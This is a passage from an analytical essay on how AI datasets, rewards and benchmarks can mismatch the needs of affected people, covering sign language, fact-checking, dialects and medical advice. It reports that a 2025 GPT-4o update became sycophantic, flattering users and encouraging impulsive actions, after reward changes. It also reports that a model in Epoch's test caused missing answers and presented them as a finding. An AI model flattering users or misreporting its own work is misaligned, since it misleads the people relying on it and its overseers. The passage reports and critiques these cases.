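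Desai and colleagues base their call for deaf leadership of the field more on who bears the consequences than on who knows more. They write that deaf researchers may not have all the answers, but that decisions would at least rest with people who have a larger stake. Their argument still depends on the third premise, a moral claim about authority, which each of the following cases gives reason to question.

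#### Members who disagree

Atwell and colleagues surveyed 42 people on several continents and asked whether anyone should develop sign language technologies. The table converts the percentages they reported into numbers of people.

| Respondents | Yes | No | Other, mostly conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaf | 13 | 1 | 7 |
| Hard of hearing | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 8 | 1 | 0 |

They also compared answers by how respondents saw deafness. Support was 77 per cent among those who saw it as a cultural identity, 62 per cent among those who saw it as both an identity and a disability, and 100 per cent among those who saw it only as a disability. But the percentages imply that the last group contained just two people, so the survey can't show that this view of deafness leads to support. It does show that some deaf people want the technology and others doubt it. It also complicates the criticism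 of translation research, since 12 of the 21 deaf respondents counted translation among the benefits. All four researchers were hearing, and they used a written questionnaire that mainly reached people online.

The European Union of the Deaf's *Sign Language in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents a "united message" that deaf people must be at the centre of every stage of AI development. This is compatible with the survey, because people can agree that they should take part in a decision but disagree about what it should be. *Cripping AI* (2026) describes heated debates in deaf communities over which kinds of signing are legitimate, and a dataset designer who collects "correct" signing has to take a side in them.

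Affected people can each know their own situation and still disagree about what they need. The designer then has several accounts to choose between, and the argument includes no rule for choosing. A designer who picks whichever group supports the existing plan is still the one making the decision. Desai and colleagues see this risk in their own proposal. They warn that attention may go to the deaf people who already have the most power, and ask which deaf researchers should lead.

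#### Preferences shaped by poor options

After a talk by De Meulder, a well-educated deaf listener with reliable access to interpreters admitted to being fed up with them. The listener's complaints included the logistics, the loss of privacy, and audism (the belief that hearing people are superior). The listener said AI "might finally free us from this system".

Others, by contrast, cannot get an interpreter. Tran, Ladner and Bragg, in *U.S. Deaf Community Perspectives on Automatic Sign Language Translation*, report a lack of adequate interpreting in the United States and suggest that automatic translation could help when no interpreter is available. Nine respondents to the survey by Atwell and colleagues mentioned interpreter shortages or limited access, and one also complained of exorbitant fees.

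These preferences are reasonable given the available choices, but someone who prefers AI to a poor interpreting service, or to none, might still choose a good interpreter over AI. If a designer asks only "Would you use this?", the answers will reflect the shortage of good interpreters as much as what people need. Designers would learn more by asking people to compare the tool with each alternative, including a good interpreter who is available on time.

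Behaviour can also be misleading evidence of what people need. Deaf people objected to hospitals' use of remote interpreters on a video screen because the technology was unreliable and they worried about trust and privacy, yet De Meulder reports that healthcare providers now consider the practice acceptable in some situations. One survey respondent described a friend with cancer who had to watch the screen while in extreme pain. A hospital that counted completed video calls would have recorded this as successful use.

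The person who spoke to De Meulder would not say any of this publicly, for fear that governments would use it as a reason to stop paying for interpreters. Deaf people with less money or less experience with AI would then suffer most. Even among deaf people, the people who welcome a tool may not be the ones harmed by a mistake.

#### A blind user and the strangers around her

Suppose a blind woman wants her phone to name the people near her. She would like to know what sighted people can see at a glance, such as who has joined the conversation or whether the man approaching her is a neighbour. For the phone to name anyone she meets, a designer would need a large collection of named faces. Some strangers object to being included. One has moved to a new city to escape a violent former partner and does not want any passer-by's phone to reveal her name.

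Both women are affected users, since one operates the system and the other is someone it identifies. Each knows her own situation best. A wrong task could harm the stranger more, although she will never use the product and nobody is likely to interview her. The argument leaves her out if "affected people" means only the intended users, but it no longer leads to a single answer if the term includes her.

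Separating the need from the means of meeting it reduces the conflict. The blind woman needs to know who is around her, and a system that recognises only friends and colleagues who have agreed to it would meet much of that need. The phone could describe everyone else without naming them. But this would not warn her about someone who had threatened her and refused to enrol. Here we can ask Wiggins's questions about how bad the harm is and whether anything else would do. The blind woman can sometimes ask people who they are, but the stranger can't make her own name secret again once the wrong person has learned it. That is a good reason not to identify everyone by default, though the blind woman would then have less information than sighted people have.

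#### People who want no system

Asking people what a system should do assumes that they want one. One deaf respondent to the survey by Atwell and colleagues opposed developing sign language technologies, and three saw no benefits in them. Another respondent did not want to rely on technology for something as important as interpreting. A further objection was that hearing people would become less willing to make adjustments, wrongly believing that "there's an app for that".

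If affected people should decide what a system is for, they must also be able to say that it shouldn't be built. But if any one of them could block it, that person could overrule the deaf people who want it. How much a refusal counts should depend on whether the person can avoid the consequences. A deaf person who dislikes signing to a phone can keep typing, but someone whose court replaces interpreters with AI has no such choice, so their refusal should count for much more.

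Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, a team of deaf and hearing researchers, propose a similar limit. They consider AI acceptable for transport announcements if deaf experts have checked the quality, but never an adequate replacement for qualified interpreters in medical consultations, legal interviews or immigration hearings. This restricts where institutions may use a system but allows its development to continue. It doesn't fully address the fear that each accepted use will lead to another, as De Meulder thinks has happened with video interpreting.

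### What designers and professionals can see

Designers and professionals can reply that people do not always know what they need or what is possible. A patient may have undiagnosed diabetes, and a speech-language pathologist may need the disfluencies that a client would rather leave out. People may also know what they need but not realize that new technology could provide it. One respondent told Atwell and colleagues that they had ignored YouTube until automatic captions improved enough to make it accessible. If asked a few years earlier what they needed from the site, this person might have said they had no interest in it.

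This reply weakens the claim that affected people know best, because people can know their own situation without knowing every medical fact or technical option. But it gives much less support to the claim that professionals should decide. The philosopher James Griffin imagines a group of scholars who can have either a library extension or exercise equipment. They need the exercise, but they want the library more. Griffin argues that the scholars should weigh the two themselves, since their own wellbeing is at issue. A doctor could tell them how sitting all day will affect their health, which may change their minds, but has no special knowledge of how much the library matters to them.

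The division between designers and users is also less sharp than the reply suggests. Sepah is deaf and works for the company that built the dictation feature, and machine learning researchers helped write the 2024 review. People like them can recognise both a need and a technical possibility, although their education and income may set them apart from many other deaf people.

A designer who believes that users have overlooked a possibility can show it to them and ask what they think. Hearing researchers built signing gloves that deaf people had not asked for, and many deaf people rejected them. Their rejection is stronger evidence than the absence of requests for captions, because they knew what they were turning down.

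## Whether general-purpose models escape the problem

Each dataset described so far had one task, such as answering a question about a photograph or predicting a patient's costs. General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, accept almost any request in ordinary language. This suggests an argument that they avoid the problem altogether:

1. A mismatch arises when someone other than the user fixes a task in advance.
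2. A general-purpose model has no fixed task, because it does what each user asks.
3. Users of these models therefore set the task themselves, and no designer can set the wrong one for them.

General-purpose models avoid much of the problem because users can describe the task they need done. The wheelchair user who found only potholes on the city's map could send a chatbot a photograph of the crossing and ask whether there is a kerb ramp. If the reply described the road surface, she could explain that she meant the pavement. Someone who stutters could ask for a clean transcript for an email and a verbatim one for therapy, without waiting for a dataset designer to choose between them.

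Models can also handle a wider range of requests than before. OpenAI says its 2026 model GPT-6 Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, analyse scientific data and create a website. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6 per cent at roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with 65.7 per cent at roughly 75 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

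But the argument applies only to the person making the request. If a lender asks a model to flag risky loan applications, the lender sets the task and the applicants can't restate it. General-purpose models may even make such mismatches more common, since an organisation can now set up a task by writing a paragraph of instructions.

The second premise is only partly true, even for the person making the request. The user chooses the request, but a model could answer it in many ways, and the developer's labels and tests influence which answers the model is trained to favour.

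### Preference labels

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on ideal responses written by people or other models. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The signals measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave.

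Some reward signals come from preference labels. An annotator compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, or a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. In a common version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

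where r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. If 70 per cent of raters prefer A, its reward will be about 0.85 higher than B's. The main model then learns to write answers that earn high rewards, including answers to requests that no rater has seen.

Developers can also write a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "tells the user when to see a doctor", and have a person or another model check each answer against it. This gives them more control over what counts as good, but an answer gets no credit for a quality the rubric's writer left out.

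A preference label records which answer somebody liked, as a proxy for which one helped. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his business plan is sound. One answer praises the plan, and another points out that he forgot about tax. He may give the praise a thumbs-up and discover the tax bill a year later, when nobody will ask him to revise his rating. A hired annotator knows even less, having no chance to run the business. Raters can also miss errors they cannot check, as the diary study of blind users found.

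### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. The updated model's responses validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, as well as flattering people.

The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed the model's memory, and brought in more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen when a developer adds up weighted signals.

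| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| User feedback | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if feedback counts for 20 per cent | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if feedback counts for 40 per cent | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The developer in this example gives more weight to what users like, which makes the flattering answer score higher than the honest one even though nobody decided to reward flattery. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment that doesn't separate the effects of the different changes, so user feedback probably contributed, but this hasn't been proven.

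OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. The model did generally well on the company's evaluation datasets, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small share of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that had helped train the model, so it was poorly suited to detecting answers that people liked but that did them no good.

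OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". In Schlangen's terms, the examples did not match the rule in words, because some of the ratings rewarded the flattery that the rule ruled out.

Users helped set the task by supplying the ratings, but only collectively. One person's thumbs-up for praise can change the answers given to someone who wanted criticism. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. It pointed to custom instructions, which let users tell the model how to behave, and promised a choice of default personalities. These options help people who know what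 they want changed, but someone whose plan the model has just called brilliant may not realise that they should ask for a harsher opinion.

OpenAI also reported that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. This fits the argument that users can find new tasks for a general-purpose model, but OpenAI had not yet adjusted its rewards and tests for this one.

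### Which work the benchmarks cover

Developers also use benchmarks to decide what to improve. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 benchmarks for agents, systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. It compared a sample of 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks with the US labour market.

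They began with O*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities each involves. They used it to build two classifications, one of occupations in 23 broad fields and another of skills such as "getting information". OpenAI's GPT-5 then read each sampled task and listed every field and skill it involved. To check the results, two people classified 90 of the tasks, and their agreement with the model was about 90 per cent.

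The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, which takes its counts from the study's charts, gives 8,622 examples of computer and mathematical work, or 45 per cent of the 19,179 that Wang and colleagues counted. (The total exceeds the number of tasks, 10,288, presumably because most tasks belong to more than one field.) Wang and colleagues put the field's share of US employment at 7.6 per cent. The 5.2 million workers on their chart would be a smaller share of the whole US workforce, so the imbalance may be larger.

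Other fields also involve a lot of computer work but appear in few benchmarks. The researchers estimate that 88 per cent of management work is digital, but management made up only 1.4 per cent of the examples. Legal work is 70 per cent digital and made up 0.3 per cent, and architecture and engineering is 71 per cent digital and made up 0.7 per cent.

Coverage of skills was similarly uneven. Benchmarks concentrated on getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1 and 2.4 per cent of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. (The paper gives the total as less than 5 per cent, though these figures add up to 5.5.) Interacting with other people is part of most jobs but had little coverage, and some skills, such as guiding and motivating subordinates, had no examples.

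Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to convenience. A benchmark designer can run a program to see whether it works, but may have to wait years to find out whether a manager made a good decision. The researchers also acknowledge that software is useful in nearly every field, so better programming could speed up other work. Their percentages describe the sample, which deliberately took only a few hundred tasks from some very large and repetitive benchmarks, and don't measure how much weight developers give to each benchmark.

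### Employment, usage and need

Employment is a weak measure of need because it counts the people who do a job, not the people who depend on it. A tenant who faces eviction without a lawyer does not increase legal employment, and someone who cares for a parent without pay is missing from the data. Wang and colleagues also compared fields by total earnings, but that measure gives a low-paid care worker less weight than a manager.

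The number of people in a job doesn't show whether they want a machine to do it. *JobBench* (2026) criticises workplace benchmarks for "telling a replacement story" when they define their scope mainly by economic value, and points to survey work on which tasks workers would like to delegate.

Another option is to look at what people already use models for. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) used a survey of Danish workers and data from more than four million prompts to Anthropic's Claude to identify six common uses: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text or ideas, and finding information. They selected suitable benchmarks for only four.

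Usage data lend some support to the emphasis on programming, but they also reflect what models already do well. In an Anthropic analysis cited by The Decoder, software development accounted for nearly half of agents' tool calls through the company's public API, close to programming's 45 per cent share of benchmark examples. If agents are bad at helping tenants, though, few tenants will use them, and their need for help won't appear in the data.

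In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue against choosing a benchmark's fields by their share of GDP or by O*NET, because AI affects some fields far more than others and many tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking the most advanced models where they matter most commercially, but the benchmark would not help someone who depends on a government benefits office find out whether the office's model makes mistakes.

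### What a benchmark score measures

A test can cover the right field without measuring what it is meant to measure. Construct validity is the extent to which a score supports claims about what a benchmark is supposed to measure, such as reasoning or safety. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from major conferences between 2018 and 2024.

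About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of these definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness" is one example. A designer's idea of a harmless answer could determine whether a chatbot reads a blind person's letter aloud or refuses because it looks private.

Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while about 41 per cent used at least some artificial ones. About 39 per cent relied at least partly on whatever data were easy to obtain. Convenient data can subtly distort a score. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with. A good score on those questions would not show that a model can handle awkward numbers.

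Only 53 per cent of the papers gave evidence that their benchmark measured the intended construct, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These findings also involve judgement, and agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged a kappa of only 0.52. The review ends in 2024, so it can't show whether newer benchmarks are better.

### Putting a person in the test

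Most benchmarks give the model a complete, prewritten question, whereas a user has to decide what to ask, what to mention and which parts of the answer to believe. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured the difference this makes. They tested two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's smaller Llama-3.1-8b, on 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. They then gave the same questions to online workers (650 in the main study), who answered some alone and others with help from one of the models. The workers earned a 10-cent bonus for each correct answer.

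Without a user involved, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points if they first tried the question themselves. A buyer comparing the two by benchmark scores would overestimate how much more the better model helps users.

Only 34 per cent of the conversations resembled the benchmark, meaning that the user entered the question almost word for word, the model answered it and the user submitted that answer. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but that people using it got wrong. The model had given the right answer in only 36 per cent of those conversations. The user had often asked a related question or left out essential information.

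The same study partly supports the argument for general-purpose models. Among people who tried a question before using a chatbot, 54 per cent of wrong answers became right with its help, and only 10 per cent of right answers became wrong. Some users also reached correct answers with a model that nearly always failed on its own, either by asking differently or by spotting its mistake. But the researchers had to tell people what to ask, so the study doesn't show how well people phrase questions about their own problems.

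#### Medical decisions

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision closer to one that people make at home. In a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, participants read an everyday medical scenario written as if they were the patient. They then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

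Three doctors had revised the ten scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each. Four others had independently listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before answering), or to a control group that used whatever they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

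The models knew far more than participants managed to get from them, as the share of cases with at least one relevant condition shows.

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 90.8 to 99.2%, depending on the model |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7 to 73.2%, depending on the model |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a model, but the groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Participants with a model chose the correct course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent of cases, while the models alone averaged 56.3 per cent.

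The first drop in the table occurred largely because people left out relevant information. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message was incomplete. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

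The second drop occurred because participants had to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34 per cent were correct. The conditions participants then listed were only slightly more accurate, with 38.7 per cent correct.

Being able to restate a request helps much less here. A person who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters has no reason to mention it, and may not be able to tell from the reply that it was missing. Doctors deal with this by asking questions. A model can do the same, but only if its developer gives credit for good questions as well as good answers in training and testing.

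Common tests did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 relevant questions from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 per cent of participants using that model succeeded with the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, and their scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to real people's. Simulation worked better for Chang and colleagues, who first trained a simulated user on real conversations. Its results correlated with those of real users at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama.

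The trial took place between August and October 2024, and newer models now outperform all three that it tested. Current models would probably do better alone, and they may also be better at asking for missing details, but the trial can't show whether people using them would do better too. The participants were also not ill, and the scenarios covered mostly common conditions, for which an ordinary web search may work well.

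### Tests on real work

More recently, the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and experiment design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task, with no human help.

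*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 per cent of the rubric items that Epoch would use to judge an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that these two newer models also failed to meet the employee standard, although they lead Epoch's index of overall capabilities. Four other models failed as well.

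The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of other models' output so tightly that 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Some of these failures will disappear as models improve. Epoch had already removed a simpler chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step.

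Epoch avoided one common source of mismatch because it set the standard for work it needed itself. But it is a single organisation with 11 tasks, and a school or hospital would need to write its own. The ban on human help also meant that no one could restate a request, as users ordinarily can. In ordinary use, an Epoch designer could look at the cluttered chart and tell the model what to remove, because they know what a good chart looks like. Many participants in the medical trial, however, could not tell which of the model's suggestions were right.

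## Finding mismatches through user research

Unlike Epoch AI, most designers don't share the work or daily life of the people they build for, so they have to find out what those people need. User research is the study of what people do and need, in which the designer still decides the task and the labels. Its methods range from interviews to trials of a finished system, and one method may reveal a need that another misses.

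### Interviews and observation

Interviews can reveal reasons that no record contains. In *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers, who investigate public claims and publish their findings. They asked each person to talk through a claim they had worked on recently, because a real case brings up details that a general question would not. For example, three interviewees explained that readers can repeat a check if the fact-checker used only freely available tools. A designer planning a better but expensive tool would be unlikely to guess this.

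However, people can't always describe what they do. Several of the fact-checkers struggled to say how they reached a verdict, and one referred to "instinct". A researcher who sat beside them might see steps they wouldn't think to mention, such as giving up on a statistics website and phoning the agency. But observation is slow. Passi and Barocas spent six months with the data science team they studied.

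Interviewees also rarely state a need in a form that a designer can use. Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomation, not Automation*, interviewed nine fact-checkers from Czech, Polish and Slovak organisations, who talked more about their problems than about technology they wanted. The researchers therefore treated each problem as evidence of a need. They then asked 24 fact-checkers in 20 European countries about 13 of the problems, and ranked them by

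$$\text{importance} = \text{median frequency} \times \text{median difficulty}$$

Frequency runs from 1 (never) to 6 (more than once a day), and difficulty from 1 (no problem, I like doing it) to 5 (I really need help).

Coordinating with other organisations had seemed urgent in the Central European interviews. The survey showed that it mattered less across the continent, while handling tips from messaging services such as WhatsApp mattered more.

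But the formula gives little weight to jobs so hard that people don't attempt them. A job that fact-checkers enjoy and do several times a day scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that they never do but badly need help with scores 1 × 5 = 5. Something like this seems to have happened with image analysis and the monitoring of messaging services, which large organisations rated as bigger problems than small ones did. Hrckova and colleagues think this is because small organisations lack the staff to take them on. The researchers also chose the 13 problems partly by whether AI could feasibly help, so the ranking omits any they considered beyond current technology.

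### What dialect speakers wanted

With only nine or ten interviews, a researcher can't tell how common an opinion is. A survey can reach enough people to compare groups, although respondents can answer only the questions on the form. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages about how useful various language tools would be for their own dialect. Most of the tools were hypothetical, and only 14 per cent of respondents knew of any that already supported their dialect.

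| Tool | Dialect input | Dialect output | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant that understands dialect | Speech | None | 71% |
| Transcription into Standard German | Speech | None | 61% |
| Transcription into written dialect | Speech | Text | 58% |
| Chatbot that understands dialect | Text | None | 52% |
| Translation into Standard German | Text | None | 52% |
| Virtual assistant that answers in dialect | Not specified | Speech | 48% |
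| Program that reads dialect text aloud | Text | Speech | 47% |
| Search engine that understands dialect | Text | None | 43% |
| Chatbot that answers in dialect | Not specified | Text | 34% |
| Translation into a foreign language | Text | None | 25% |
| Spelling or grammar checker | Text | Text | 25% |

Respondents generally preferred tools that accept dialect over tools that produce it, and speech tools over text tools. For example, 71 per cent supported an assistant that understood dialect, while 48 per cent supported the same assistant if it answered in dialect. Several worried that a tool would not reproduce their dialect accurately.

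Spellcheckers met the most opposition, with 59 per cent against. Two-thirds of respondents write their dialect at least occasionally, but 65 per cent did not want a standard spelling for it. Some said their writing should reflect local pronunciation, and that they would resent a program changing it to an arbitrary standard. More careful labelling could not resolve this objection, because anyone who labels data for a spellchecker has to decide which spellings are correct.

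These preferences would have been hard to predict from people's use of existing tools. Blaschke and colleagues point out that Europeans use translation, search and spellchecking more than any other language tools, yet all three ranked fairly low for dialects.

Averages also hid differences between regions. Among the 46 Swiss respondents, 87 per cent wanted an assistant that understood their dialect. The 58 speakers of Low German, a regional language of northern Germany with several proposed spelling systems, favoured spellcheckers and translation more than other respondents from Germany and Austria did.

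The researchers recruited partly through dialect and heritage societies, and about a third of respondents were active in preserving their dialect. They were more enthusiastic about many of the tools, including translation and spellcheckers. Removing their answers barely changed the tools' ranking, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The stuttering survey, which recruited through speech-language pathologists, had a similar weakness.

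Calling an imaginary tool "useful" is also ambiguous, since people may be thinking of their community and have no plans to use it themselves. Blaschke and colleagues considered also asking "Would you use it if it existed?", but they wanted a short questionnaire and doubted that the answers would be accurate. "Not useful" could mean that a tool would do harm or only that it would be dull. The 71 per cent figure is a good reason to build a prototype of the assistant, but it doesn't predict how many people would use one.

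### Diaries and logs

Once people have a working tool, researchers can study how they use it. In a diary study, participants record each use soon after it happens, as the blind users of VisionPal did for two weeks. This captures small failures that people might forget before an interview. But participants have agreed to keep using the tool, so the study may not show when they would normally have given up.

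Usage logs record what every user does with a system, without relying on users' memories. De Vries and colleagues note that companies have such logs for assistants like Siri but rarely publish them, because of customer privacy and because the data is commercially valuable.

Even a complete log stops recording people once they stop using a system that fails them. Suppose a voice assistant starts with 1,000 users who all make the same number of requests. It fails on 10 per cent of requests from the 800 who speak something close to Standard German, and on 60 per cent from the 200 who speak a strong dialect. Overall, 20 per cent of requests fail, and dialect speakers account for 60 per cent of the failures. Three months later, 40 people in the larger group and 160 dialect speakers have given up. The assistant has not improved, but the logged failure rate has fallen to 12.5 per cent, and dialect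 speakers now account for only 24 per cent of the failures. To learn what went wrong for the 160, the designer would have to contact people who no longer appear in the data.

Records of professionals' choices can mislead designers in the same way. A designer could train a model to recognise claims worth checking using data on which claims fact-checkers investigated. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) warns that this is unreliable, because fact-checkers lack the time to investigate many claims that deserve it. The model would learn to treat those claims as not worth checking.

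### Four steps for a system that doesn't exist yet

Someone designing a new kind of system has no logs to study, and people's opinions of it would be guesses. De Vries and colleagues propose a four-step procedure for this situation. They wrote it for systems that people operate in ordinary language, and one of their suggestions is an interface to government statistics. For fact-checkers, it might work like this:

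1. **Find the users and the task.** The designer identifies people who would benefit from the interface and checks that it would serve them better than the alternatives. Fact-checkers already search statistical offices' websites and telephone officials, so the new system would have to improve on both.
2. **Simulate the system.** Fact-checkers type their questions, and a hidden person, called the wizard, turns each one into a database query and returns the result. The designer records the conversations and the queries.
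3. **Train a model.** The model learns to produce the wizard's queries from the conversations.
4. **Test it with the same kind of users.** Fact-checkers try the trained system, and the designer measures how satisfied they are compared with users of an existing interface or a rival model.

The second step, known as a Wizard of Oz study, shows what people ask for when they want an answer, before anyone has built the system. Ideally, participants believe they are talking to a machine, since people adjust their language to the listener. De Vries and colleagues doubted that users in 2020 would believe this, given how long a human wizard takes to reply, and did not require it.

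A competent wizard also makes the simulation too smooth. A trained model will sometimes misunderstand a request in a way that no person would, and the user will then have to correct it, but the recorded conversations contain no examples of this. Common automatic tests don't measure how users handle such errors either, because they give the model a correct conversation up to a certain point and score only its next reply. Designers therefore need the trial in step four to find out whether users can recover from the system's mistakes.

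Trial participants have to be the intended users. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations from a disinformation detector helped members of the public identify false information but did not help journalists. A designer who tested the explanations only on the public might have wrongly concluded that they would help journalists too.

Cost is the main obstacle to the procedure. Most carefully run collections in the past contained only tens or hundreds of utterances, far too few to train a modern model from scratch. The procedure also leaves out people who never operate the system, such as loan applicants.

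### Comparing a dataset with fact-checkers' accounts

A designer can find mismatches in an existing dataset by comparing each of its main design choices with what users say about the same point. Automated fact-checking is a good subject for this comparison because both the design choices and users' views are well documented.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, without knowing which sentence it came from. In the competition built on the dataset, described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), a system had to give the right label and return the Wikipedia sentences that justified it. Annotators agreed fairly well on the labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.68, so noisy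 labels are not the main concern here.

The table compares these choices with the accounts of fact-checkers in the studies by Hrckova, Nakov, Warren and their colleagues.

| | FEVER | Fact-checkers' accounts | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Judge a claim adapted from Wikipedia | Find claims worth checking, the evidence, and other versions of the same claim | The dataset leaves out much of the work they want help with |
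| Output | One of three labels, with supporting sentences | An article that explains the verdict and lets readers repeat the check | A label doesn't explain a claim that is partly true or misleading |
| Evidence source | Wikipedia | Official data, original studies, recordings and experts | They could not cite the evidence |
| Error costs | Every wrong label counts the same | Publishing a wrong verdict can ruin readers' trust | The score doesn't favour a cautious system |

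#### The task

The fact-checkers interviewed by Hrckova and colleagues wanted help with monitoring the internet and finding evidence. One said that finding copies of the same falsehood took about half the team's time. They enjoyed the challenge of deciding whether a claim was true and did not see it as a problem.

The fact-checkers interviewed by Warren and colleagues objected to automating the whole job, but not to automation in general. Six of the ten already used AI tools to spot claims, and occasional errors did not trouble them because a missed or useless suggestion did little harm. Nakov and colleagues report that most fact-checkers in earlier interviews by the British organisation Full Fact did not expect to use automated verification in the foreseeable future.

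Those predictions are now dated. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a language model that wrote Community Notes, the short corrections that X users attach to posts and other users rate. The model's notes met the raters' standard at scale, though it had little advantage on posts about AI-generated content. The raters were volunteers judging short notes, so their approval doesn't show that a newsroom could publish a model's verdicts under its own name. Still, the result shows that fact-checkers' doubts about what AI can do are weaker evidence than their descriptions of their own work.

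FEVER's claims are also simpler than the ones fact-checkers deal with. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020), annotators negated claims trivially, by adding the word "not". The people Warren and colleagues interviewed found half-true claims harder to investigate and explain than false ones.

#### The output

Fact-checkers want readers to be able to follow every step to the verdict. Some organisations publish their verdicts as full sentences, which can say exactly which part of a claim is wrong. Warren and colleagues report that dataset designers often leave these organisations out because their verdicts don't fit a set of labels. Designers also merge labels such as "mixture" and "unproven" into "not enough information". "Mixture" means that a claim is partly true, and "unproven" means that nobody could establish whether it is true, so merging them removes information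 readers need. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collects 118,112 claims from 39 organisations, including those without rating scales, but it too converts the verdicts to a uniform set of labels.

A confidence score would not meet the need for an explanation. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one interviewee asked. Another wanted the reason for the doubt, for example that the data came from a scientist with several retracted papers. Interviewees disagreed about how faithful an explanation had to be. Some would accept a simplified account that they could show to readers, even if the model did not work that way. Another feared that the tool would make up its account of its method as well as its answer.

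#### The evidence

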